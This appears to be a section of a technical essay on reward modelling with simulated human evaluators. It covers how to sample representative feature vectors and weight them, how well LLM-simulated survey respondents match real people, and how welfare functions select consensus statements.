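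How representative the evaluators need to be depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Evaluators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case they should resemble the designers. They may supply evidence, in which case questions of fact call for experts and questions about community standards call for something like an opinion poll. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves, because they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

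Simulated evaluators can only supply evidence about people's preferences. A feature vector may describe a randomly chosen citizen, but that citizen hasn't decided anything, so a social rating is closer to a poll than to a vote. A developer who wants Coyne's kind of authority has to let real people decide something, such as the welfare function or the definition of the population.

### What the sample has to reproduce

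Conitzer and colleagues judge a group of evaluators by its purpose: training on their feedback should lead to nearly the same alignment as training on everyone's. The corresponding test for feature vectors is that, for the responses that training will encounter,

W(ψ(x, f_1, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)) ≈ W(ψ(x, f, y) for every stakeholder).

By this test, the sample needn't match the population on features that don't affect predicted ratings. If left-handed people rate chatbots the same way as everyone else, their share of the sample doesn't matter. Combinations of features matter if their joint effect in ψ differs from the sum of their separate effects. The test can't detect errors in ψ itself, because the same model appears on both sides of the comparison.

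*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare a feature's distribution in a panel with its distribution in the population. This distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose 40% of a population are 30 years old and 60% are 60, while the sample is half and half. Turning the sample into the population means moving a tenth of it by 30 years, so the distance is 3 years. If a year of age changes a predicted rating by at most 0.05 points, the sample's mean predicted rating differs from the population's by at most 0.15 points.

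### Selecting people

A developer with a complete list of the population can draw people from it at random. Stratified sampling improves on this by dividing the population into groups and drawing a fixed number from each. Suppose half the population would rate a response 2 and the other half 8. A random draw of 100 people rarely contains exactly 50 from each half, so its mean rating has a standard error of 0.3. Drawing 50 from each half removes this error. Stratified sampling requires a list that records each person's group, and it helps only if ratings differ between groups.

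If the vectors contain written opinions or past choices, people have to supply them, and most decline. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, which are randomly selected panels that deliberate on public policy, have the same problem. They invite thousands of people at random, and an algorithm selects the panel from those who volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that graduates and some other groups are over-represented among volunteers. Organisers therefore set quotas, for example between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. Quotas can apply to age, gender and education at once without fixing the number of people in every combination, so they are more flexible than stratified sampling.

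Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, and the method of choosing between them affects each volunteer's chance of selection. In nine of the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, an older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance. Their algorithm makes the lowest chance as high as possible. With it, the least likely volunteer in each of the ten assemblies had between 26% and 65% of the chance an equal lottery would have given everyone.

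Equal chances matter to citizens because a seat is an opportunity to influence policy. No one loses that opportunity when a developer leaves out an anonymous vector, but if certain combinations of features almost never appear, the social rating doesn't reflect the people who have them.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. The result is the same as drawing random panels from the volunteers until one happens to comply, which would take hopelessly long, so they use a faster algorithm. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. To see how well the panels represented groups without quotas, they removed one category, such as age, and checked whether the panels still met its quotas by chance. Their panels did so more often than those from algorithms like Flanigan and colleagues', which never met some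 of the hidden quotas. A developer could test a sample of feature vectors in the same way, by hiding a feature whose distribution is known.

Another approach corrects for some people being more likely to volunteer than others. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) assumes each person i accepts an invitation with probability q_i, and uses these probabilities to give everyone nearly the same chance of reaching the panel. If 8% of graduates accept and 2% of other people do, a volunteer without a degree should be about four times as likely to be selected as one with a degree. This works only if the features used to estimate q_i explain why people volunteer. If people who distrust AI refuse to take part regardless of their education, the panel will contain too few of them.

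### Weights for the people a developer already has

Post-stratification changes how much each person counts instead of who takes part. If group s makes up a share P_s of the population and S_s of the sample, each member gets the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested such weights by training a classifier for offensive tweets. They simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one quicker to take offence than the other. A skewed sample had six judgements from the tolerant type and three from the sensitive type on every tweet, which gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. They applied these weights by including each judgement from the sensitive type twice.

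With the correction, the model's predicted probabilities that people would find a tweet offensive became about as accurate as with a balanced sample. On hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction helped only with ambiguous tweets. The models' yes-or-no classifications hardly differed between samples, so a developer who checks only those could easily miss the effect of a skewed sample.

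This test favoured weighting because the weights used the feature that caused the disagreement. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only when the features correlate with people's judgements, and that it needs reliable population figures and honest answers from evaluators. Their method also trains a pooled model, so it can correct an average but can't supply the individual ratings needed to calculate a minimum or Nash product.

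Weights also make results less precise. In the earlier example, three rural pensioners among 1,000 evaluators represented 10% of the population. If ratings vary equally in all groups, the weighted mean of the 1,000 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 241 equally weighted ones. RLCHF hides this loss of precision, because the developer can put 10,000 rural pensioners in the sample of vectors even though ψ was still trained on ratings from only three.

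### Raking to known totals

With many features, post-stratification has too few people to fill most combinations of categories. Raj's version of PRISM has 1,391 participants and 24 demographic variables, which would give almost 17 million combinations even if each variable had only two categories. Official statistics also rarely give the population's share of each combination. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, needs only the total for each category. It adjusts the weights to match one feature's totals, then the next feature's, and repeats until all the totals match.

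Suppose 100 evaluators include 50 young people and 60 urban residents, with 40 people in both groups, while the population is 40% young and 50% urban. The first step multiplies the weights of young evaluators by 40/50 and those of older evaluators by 60/50. The weighted sample is then 56% urban, so the next step multiplies the weights of urban residents by 50/56 and those of rural residents by 50/44.

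| | Evaluators | After matching age | After matching location | Final | Population if age and location are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 40 | 32 | 28.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Young rural | 10 | 8 | 9.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Older urban | 20 | 24 | 21.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Older rural | 30 | 36 | 40.9 | 40 | 30 |

After the first round, the young make up 37.7% instead of 40%, so the process starts again with age. It ends at the figures in the fourth column, which match both totals exactly.

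The last two columns have the same totals but different combinations. Among the evaluators, the odds of being urban are 40 to 10 for the young and 20 to 30 for the older, which is an odds ratio of

(40 × 30) / (10 × 20) = 6.

Each step of raking multiplies the weights of everyone in an age group or type of location by the same number. That number appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the odds ratio, so it cancels and the odds ratio stays at 6. If age and location are unrelated in the population, the population's odds ratio is 1, and raking gives young rural people half the weight they should have.

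This can change which response wins. Suppose young rural people rate y at 2, everyone else rates it at 8, and all rate y′ at 7. The mean rating of y is 7.4 with the raked weights, so it beats y′, but 6.8 in the actual population, so it loses. If age and location each added a fixed amount to a rating, both sets of weights would give the same mean. Raking is a reasonable approximation when combinations of traits have little effect beyond those of the separate traits, which developers can check by testing whether including combinations improves ψ's predictions.

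### Census records and synthetic people

A developer can draw feature vectors from microdata, which are anonymised census or survey records that each list one person's age, education, household and work. If the developer draws records at random, in proportion to how many people each one represents, the sample will contain real combinations of these features even if nobody has listed which combinations matter. The sample will also leave out anyone the source leaves out, such as people without a fixed address, and it can only include features that the census or survey asked about.

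When no suitable records exist, or privacy rules prevent access to them, a developer can generate synthetic ones. A simple generator draws an age from the age distribution, then a level of education from the distribution for that age, then an occupation from the distribution for that age and education. Drawing each feature independently would match the overall distribution of each feature but would also produce implausible combinations, such as 19-year-old surgeons.

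Generators are least reliable when they combine sources that never recorded the same people. Suppose one survey covers age and religion, and another covers age and views on euthanasia. In one age group, half the people are religious and half oppose euthanasia. If the opponents are exactly the religious people, the group contains only religious opponents and secular supporters. A generator that uses only the separate surveys and treats religion and opinion as unrelated within each age group will produce four equally common types, including secular opponents and religious supporters who don't exist. Its output will still match the totals in both surveys. Asking a language model to write personas replaces this explicit assumption with whatever associations the model has learned.

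### Features that predict and features that someone has counted

People's past choices and written opinions predict their ratings better than the age, sex, region and education recorded in a census, but there are no official statistics on how those choices and opinions are distributed. Nobody can look up what share of Brazilians have a positive third coordinate in a learned embedding, and the coordinates change when the developer retrains the model. The developer therefore has to choose between a sample that matches the population on weakly predictive features and one with more predictive features whose distribution the developer has to guess.

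A bridging model tries to combine the two. Let d stand for census features and g for richer ones, such as a written opinion. The developer takes a survey that recorded both, estimates how g varies among people with the same d, and applies the result to the census:

P(g in the population) = Σ_d P(d in the census) · P(g given d in the survey).

If 70% of young respondents and 40% of older ones want blunt answers, and the population is 40% young, the estimated share of the population that wants blunt answers is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 52%. To make a feature vector, the developer draws a census record and then draws a value of g from survey respondents similar to that person.

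The formula assumes that people who responded hold the same opinions as people with the same census features who didn't. PRISM could supply the survey part, but its participants chose to join a study about AI, and a 60-year-old who did so may differ from other 60-year-olds in the opinions that matter. PRISM is also small for this purpose, averaging fewer than 19 people per country in Raj's version.

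Whether bridging helps also depends on the welfare function. If the same evaluators supply both the ratings and the link between d and g, the richer features don't improve the estimate of the population mean. Averaging the predictions over everyone with the same d gives the average rating of evaluators with that d, which a simpler model trained on d alone would estimate directly. This holds for numerical ratings and ideal fits. With pairwise choices, g can still help by separating people who disagree. Richer features also improve the mean when their distribution comes from a better source than the evaluators. For the Nash product or the minimum, they are useful even without a better source, because they show how much people with the same d differ.

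The best source would be a survey that uses the same questions as the sign-in form and samples the population at random. The developer can arrange this by copying questions, such as how important religion is in someone's life, from a good national survey onto the form. The answers may predict ratings less well than a written opinion about chatbots, but their distribution in the population is known.

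For embeddings, a developer could recruit a few hundred people using the selection methods of citizens' assemblies, collect several dozen choices from each, and use their fitted embeddings as the sample. These people would not have to judge every new prompt, as a jury would. But whenever retraining changed the embedding, they would have to take part again unless they had let the developer keep their choices.

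### Groups missing from the training data

Drawing vectors from the whole population deliberately departs from the distribution ψ was trained on, so the sample may include groups that ψ has never seen. In post-stratification, a missing group is obvious because its weight P_s / S_s divides by zero. Raking can hide the gap, because no factor can fill an empty combination, but the totals may still match when other people take up the weight. The gap is even harder to notice in RLCHF, because the vectors are present in the right numbers and ψ returns a plausible rating for each. If a group missing from the training data makes up 15% of the population, and ψ predicts 7 where its members would give 3, the mean is 0.6 too high however large N is.

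The developer can at least calculate whether the missing group could change which response has the higher mean. Suppose the other people prefer y to y′ by 0.8 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The missing group could prefer y′ by as much as 9 points. If it makes up 5% of the population, it can contribute at most 0.45 points in favour of y′, against 0.76 from everyone else in favour of y, so y still has the higher mean. At 15% the figures are 1.35 and 0.68, and the developer can't tell which response has the higher mean without asking the group. If the developer uses the minimum instead of the mean, even a very small missing group can matter, because one person who would rate y at 1 lowers its score to 1.

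### How many vectors each welfare function needs

If W is the mean, the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of N. When predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 1,000 random vectors has a standard error of 0.06, and reducing that to 0.006 takes 100,000 vectors. The size of the population hardly affects the error, so a sample for India needn't be larger than one for Iceland.

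Comparing many responses costs surprisingly little. Brustle and colleagues prove that a random panel is within ε of the population on each of ℓ numerical features, with probability 1 − δ, if its size is of order

(1/ε²) · (log ℓ + log(1/δ)).

Each person also has a predicted rating for each response, so these ratings can be treated as features. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that about 4,600 vectors are enough to put the mean rating of one response within 0.02 of the population's mean with 95% probability. About 21,900 vectors are enough for a million responses at once. Similarly, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) show in *Can a Few Decide for Many?* that, in a model where people prefer options closer to them, a random panel can make nearly optimal decisions if its size grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

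Hoeffding's bound assumes that the responses were fixed before the sample was drawn, but reinforcement learning searches for responses that score well with that particular sample. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies decisions based on a limited number of people's preferences on a limited number of issues. It proves that the amount of data sufficient for a reliable choice grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the policies being considered. A flexible policy can overfit a sample of people just as it can overfit other data. Drawing new vectors at every training step prevents this overfitting when the combined reward is the mean, and even ten vectors per step give the right reward on average. With the minimum, small batches give rewards that are too high, because they usually miss the least satisfied people.

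If ψ is linear in f, the developer can compute the mean reward without drawing a sample. The average of w(x, y)·f_i over the population is w(x, y)·f̄, where f̄ is the average feature vector, so one imaginary person with average features, such as 0.51 for female and 0.4 for pensioner, produces the same reward as the whole population. Dai and Fleisig describe each evaluator's reward this way, as a list of weights on features of the text. Linearity also eases the conflict between predictive features and census features, because the developer has to estimate only the population average of each embedding coordinate, not their joint distribution. The shortcut fails for the minimum and the Nash product, which depend on how far people differ from the average.

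The geometric mean changes little with N once the sample is large, but errors in ψ lower it. If everyone would rate a response 7 and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, the geometric mean settles at about 6.8.

The minimum keeps falling as N grows. With independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of 100 predictions is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the true rating, and the lowest of 10,000 is about 3.9 below. The response that everyone rates 7 would therefore score about 3.2 with 100 vectors and 1.2 with 10,000. A blander response that everyone rates 5, but whose errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5, would score about 3.7 and 3.1. It would win in both cases, even though everyone prefers the other response. Training on this reward would push the policy towards responses whose ratings ψ predicts accurately.

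A small random sample can miss rare groups. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample needs about 3,000 vectors. But the minimum doesn't depend on how common each rating is, so a developer who uses it doesn't need a sample that matches the population's proportions. The developer should make sure that the sample covers every group ψ can predict well, and can oversample rare groups to do so.

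Averaging before taking the minimum reduces the effect of errors. The mean of the lowest 5% of predictions doesn't drift as N grows, but in the example it is 3.9 for the better response and 4.0 for the bland one, so the bland one still scores higher. The lowest of ten group means, with 1,000 vectors in each group, is about 6.9 for the better response and about 5.0 for the bland one, which is the right order. This method protects groups instead of individuals, so the developer has to decide which groups count, and averaging doesn't reduce an error that ψ makes about a whole group.

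## Tests of simulated people against real survey answers

A developer can use a language model to write the descriptions that serve as feature vectors. Researchers call these invented descriptions personas. A model can also play the person described and rate responses, replacing a ψ trained on evaluators' judgements, so a developer who uses models for both tasks needs no evaluators.

Either the persona set or the simulated ratings can be wrong while the other is accurate. For example, a persona set may contain the right number of retired Catholic farmers in each region, yet a language model may give every one of them the opinions it associates with retired Catholic farmers. Comparing the set with a census tests only who is in it, so testing the ratings requires answers from real people.

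### How researchers build persona sets

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) made an early case for testing alignment methods on invented people. They drew attributes such as age and income from the public records of the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then used GPT-4 to find profiles with contradictions and removed them, about 8.5% of the total. They added scores for the Big Five personality traits, using probabilities from a published inventory, and picked core values and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. This process produced 1,586 personas.

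Only the demographic attributes have official statistics behind them. Nobody has counted how many Americans hold each core value on the list.

To create preferences, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions from PRISM without seeing any persona, then rewrite each answer to suit one. They assumed the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the persona, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. Since GPT-4 also wrote both answers, this shows the model is consistent, but not that people who fit the description would choose the same way.

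The check with human participants has a similar limit, because the participants were imitating someone else. Eighty people, four for each of 20 personas, answered ten questions as if they were the person described. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people and GPT-4 interpret a description alike. If both hold the same stereotype of rural pensioners, for example, they will agree even if real rural pensioners would answer differently.

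Newer persona sets cover more countries. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), now consist of ten regional datasets in 15 language or script editions. A statistical model derived from census data generates each person's attributes, and a language model uses these and personality descriptors to write the persona in two stages. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) uses a similar method and presents its population as statistically representative, but this can hold only for the attributes drawn from the census, not for the details a language model adds.

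Even the demographic match depends on which official statistics are used for comparison. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares one persona set's combinations of sex, age and region with official statistics, and the measured fit changes with the date of those statistics and with whether they come from the resident register or the census. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

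Some methods also try to base the opinions on evidence. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the links between demographics, attitudes and outcomes from a database of more than 11,000 studies of human participants. Its simulated populations did well on belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but had mixed results on income redistribution. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from social media data. It first matches them to a population's demographics, then separately compares their opinions with real survey answers.

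### From demographic prompts to long interviews

Researchers compared simulated and real answers before most of these persona sets existed. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model short backstories based on real survey participants and reported that its answers reproduced the distribution of opinions within subgroups. But Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) and found, according to a summary in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), that simulated answers can come close to survey averages but vary too little, and that some links between people's characteristics and their answers have the wrong sign.

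One response was to give the model much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The original result became well known as "85% accuracy". *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, not the share of answers that matched.

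A revised version of the study, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for 150 questions:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants, with demographics | 62.2% |
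| Model fine-tuned on other participants, with interviews and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by 79.5% gives the best prompted simulation a score of 92%. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the same scale, even though it doesn't distinguish between people, so scores like the original 85% are less impressive than they sound. Using demographics, which are all that a census record provides, adds about one point of accuracy over predicting the most common answer.

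The fine-tuned models resemble ψ most closely, because they learn from other people's answers to the question they have to predict. Decision trees trained this way, without a language model, matched 72.6% of answers when given each person's demographics and other survey answers. Detailed information about each person therefore mattered more than the type of model. A developer may not need a full two-hour interview with each person, since simulations given a random fifth of each interview still matched 67.1% of answers.

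Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

A larger set of tests gave a much less favourable result. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 all of a person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions and told it to respond as that person would, a setup called a digital twin. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared the twins' answers with the real ones on 164 outcomes. The correlation across people averaged 0.20, and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise it above 0.23.

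Peng and colleagues measure accuracy as one minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, divided by the range of the scale. Full twins scored 74.8%, the model given only demographics 74.6%, the model given no information about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. In an earlier test, similar twins had reached 88% of people's own consistency.

The two studies may be compatible because they tested different kinds of questions. Park, Zou and colleagues predicted answers to questions about politics, religion and family, topics that their interviews and surveys had also covered. They removed near-duplicate questions, but estimate that participants' interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested predictions on new topics, such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. RLCHF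 is probably closer to the second case, because chatbots answer questions on so many topics.

The errors did not cancel out across people either. On a typical outcome, the twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of about ten real people would be roughly as accurate. Simulating more twins would not reduce this error, because the twins share it.

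### A representative sample with the wrong opinions

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a good list of people does not guarantee good answers. Pew made a digital twin of every respondent in parts of three national surveys, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), each twin received the person's demographics, 71 answers from an earlier survey and GPT-5.1's observations about the person. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questions one at a time, and the researchers weighted the twins as they would real respondents.

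The twins therefore represented the population about as well as the survey's own respondents did. Their answers still differed from the real results by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of them. The error came from the simulated answers, so better sampling or weighting could not have removed it.

Some errors came from opinions changing faster than the model. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April 2026, while the estimate from the twins was 46% both times. The direction of other errors depended on the model used. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, and Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate. Replacing one model with the other could therefore change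 the social rating even if the population and the welfare function stayed the same.

### Too little variation, and what it does to welfare

The digital twins built by Peng and colleagues varied less than real people on 94% of outcomes. Park, Zou and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics had 70% of the standard deviation of real people's answers, while those based on interviews and survey answers had 87%. Newer models don't necessarily preserve variation better, since the older GPT-4o lost little variation when prompted with demographics.

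Rare opinions can vanish entirely. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Among the human respondents, this never happened. A question about abortion shows why an average can hide the problem. Suppose a chatbot response defends legal abortion, and people rate it 10, 7, 4 or 1 according to their own view:

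| View on abortion (assumed rating) | Real adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases (10) | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases (7) | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases (4) | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases (1) | 11% | 0% |
| **Mean rating** | 6.18 | 6.27 |
| **Geometric mean** | 5.23 | 5.95 |
| **Minimum** | 1 | 4 |

The mean hardly changes, so a utilitarian developer would lose little. But Nash welfare computed from the simulated ratings ranks this response above one that everybody rates 5.5, while the real ratings put it below. The simulated minimum also ranks this response above one that everybody rates 3, although 11% of real people would give this response a 1.

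The size of the effect depends on the variance. For moderate differences between people, the geometric mean is roughly the mean minus a penalty equal to the variance divided by twice the mean. In this example the simulated standard deviation is 71% of the real one, so the simulated variance is about half the real variance and Nash welfare loses much of its penalty for inequality. Reduced variation therefore favours divisive responses, most strongly under the welfare functions that a developer would choose to avoid such responses.

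Independent errors in ψ have the opposite effect on the minimum, as the previous section showed, but the two effects need not cancel out. A developer could stretch the simulated ratings until their spread matched that of real ratings, but would need real ratings to measure that spread. Stretching also could not restore the opponents of all abortion as a separate group, because it moves everyone who gave the same answer by the same amount.

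Training on real answers helps more. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on an earlier round of a survey learned which questions divide people most, but still underestimated how divided people were. Park, Zou and colleagues used a fine-tuned model that was given interviews and survey answers. Compared with demographic prompts, it reduced the gap between simulated and real answers by a median of 69% on eight statistical measures, including variation.

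Another remedy is to have the model predict the distribution of opinions in each group instead of simulating individuals. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a finding that models describe the distribution of a group's opinions better than they simulate its members. A developer could ask the model what share of each group would give a response each possible rating, and then weight the groups by population. This is enough to calculate any response-level welfare function, but a policy-level one also requires knowing how the same person would rate different responses.

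### Stereotyped differences between groups

Simulations understate disagreement within groups and often overstate differences between them. Pew Research Center found that 95% of simulated Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real ones. Among Democrats and those leaning Democratic, 86% of simulated respondents thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45% of real ones.

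These two errors can offset each other in the whole population's variation, so a developer has to check each group separately. Suppose Republicans who view Israel favourably would rate some response 8 and other Republicans would rate it 3. The real mean for Republicans would be 5.9, but the simulated mean would be 7.75. Taking the minimum of group means would not correct this error.

More information about each person reduces stereotyping in some studies but not all. Peng and colleagues found that twins built from full data about a person gave answers closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to the person's own. Park, Zou and colleagues found the reverse. Their simulations, built from interviews and survey answers, agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction. These simulations still linked attitudes too strongly to political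 ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the real people and 0.57 for simulations using demographic prompts.

Models can also predict a group difference that doesn't exist or miss a real one. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the simulations ranked the 22 candidate questions by average answer in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, when the real difference was 0.11 in the other direction. They also missed most of a real difference between city and county residents.

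There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models reproduced most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions. For a chatbot with users worldwide, differences between cultures may matter more than those between demographic groups.

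### Worse accuracy for some groups

Pew Research Center's simulated answers were off by an average of 12.5 points for White adults and 15.1 for Black adults. The errors were 13.6 points for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans, including those who lean towards each party. Some errors in opposite directions cancel out when the parties are combined, so the error for the whole population was lower, at 12.4 points, and is a poor guide to the error for each group.

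Peng and colleagues' simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some of these gaps may exist because certain people answer less consistently, which researchers can check by asking them the same questions again. In the study by Park, Zou and colleagues, simulations prompted with demographics were 6.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted level of education than for the worst. Using interviews and survey answers reduced this gap to 2.7 points, no larger than the 3.5-point gap in people's own consistency, but the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

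### From survey answers to ratings of responses

Even perfect agreement on survey questions would not show that simulated people rate chatbot responses as real people do. Someone who opposes abortion may rate a balanced answer about it highly, or give a low rating to a clumsy answer that takes their side. Ratings also depend on length, tone and how much the reader already knows. In Pew Research Center's comparison, 98% of the simulated adults but only 52% of real adults correctly identified which of the listed rights the First Amendment guarantees. Simulated raters with that much knowledge could give a low rating to an explanation that about half of adults need.

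Park, Zou and colleagues also tested whether better predictions of attitudes lead to better predictions of choices. Their participants played five economic games for real money. Adding interviews and survey answers raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by 12 points over demographics, but did not improve predictions in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the added interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

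Peng and colleagues also found discouraging results for ratings. The twins' answers correlated less with people's when the task was to judge something as positive or negative, as evaluators of chatbots do. The twins were also more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and they gave ideas lower creativity ratings for coming from humans. A bias like this could affect every rating of a machine's answer.

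Researchers could use PRISM to test simulated people directly. They could give a language model everything each participant reported except the ratings, have it rate the same responses, and compare the mean, spread and lowest ratings in each group with the real ones. Having new participants rate the same responses twice, two weeks apart, would show how much of the remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency.

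## Experiments that select or train models with a welfare function

Accurate predictions of people's ratings help RLCHF only if people also like the responses that score well on those predictions. Bakker and colleagues ran the closest early test of this with human participants. They used a language model to write statements about British political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit, and looked for statements that a small group with differing views would agree with. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined these predictions to select a statement.

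### Statements chosen by predicted agreement

The study involved 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question, then rated several statements from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality. Everyone rated each statement twice, and the researchers dropped the ratings of about a third of participants because their two answers differed too much.

The reward model was a version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It took a question, one person's written opinion and one statement as input and returned a score, so the opinion served as the feature vector f. For training, the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons, discarded pairs whose ratings differed by at most one point, and fitted the model to the remaining 10,434 pairs with the standard Bradley–Terry method. Every session had new participants,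 so the model had to predict agreement from a single paragraph by someone whose ratings were not in its training data, which is the kind of prediction RLCHF needs.

A second version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on well-rated statements, generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. The reward model scored every candidate for every member, and the group saw the candidate with the highest W. In most of the tests, W was the mean of the members' scores. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning, so they used W only to select from statements the language model had already written.

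In over 70% of comparisons, groups agreed more, on average, with these statements than with those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted. In a separate experiment with 224 people, the win rate was 80% when Chinchilla's prompt contained three worked examples and 82% when it contained none.

Those win rates combine the effects of fine-tuning and selection. To separate them, Bakker and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model without selection, having it generate a single statement. Their regression implies that fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49% over the prompt with examples, and that selection added another 13%. On topics missing from the training data, the figures were 42% and 30%.

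Selection mattered more for unanimity. When members took different sides on a question, the full system produced, 41% of the time, a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The fine-tuned model without selection did so 32% of the time, no better than the prompted models (32% and 34%), so all of the improvement came from the predictions about individuals.

The researchers also compared the model's statements with opinions the participants had written. In groups of four, each person rated three of the model's statements and the other three members' opinions. People rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or 60% on unfamiliar topics. This comparison favours the model because the participants had written their own views without looking for common ground.

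To better test whether the system used people's opinions, the researchers secretly withheld the opinions of one or two members for some statements. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but they rated quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The system was therefore doing more than writing statements that anybody would like. But the language model also received the opinions, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the reward model.

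### Three welfare functions with the same results

In another experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the mean, the Nash product or the minimum of the predicted scores. They then applied all three formulas to the members' actual ratings. If the welfare function W worked as intended, the statements selected with each formula should have scored highest on that formula.

None of the formulas had the expected advantage. Of the nine comparisons (three pairs of formulas on three measures), only one differed reliably from chance. In that one, contrary to expectation, the statements chosen by the mean had a higher minimum than those chosen by the minimum. If the comparisons were independent, at least one of the nine would fall outside its 95% interval by chance 37% of the time, so one such result is unremarkable.

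This is a serious result for RLCHF, whose main appeal is that developers can choose W openly and that the choice matters. The result has several possible explanations, with different implications.

One explanation is that the participants were too similar. Everyone in the group took the same side in about half of the rounds on familiar topics and 63% of those on unfamiliar ones. Even when people disagree on the question, they may agree on which statement is better. In one group of four, three people opposed a ban on smoking at home and one supported it. The selected statement, which opposed the ban, got ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7. A statement from the model without selection, which supported a ban where children are present, got 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four people, including the one who wanted a ban, rated the selected statement higher, so it has the higher mean, geometric mean and minimum.

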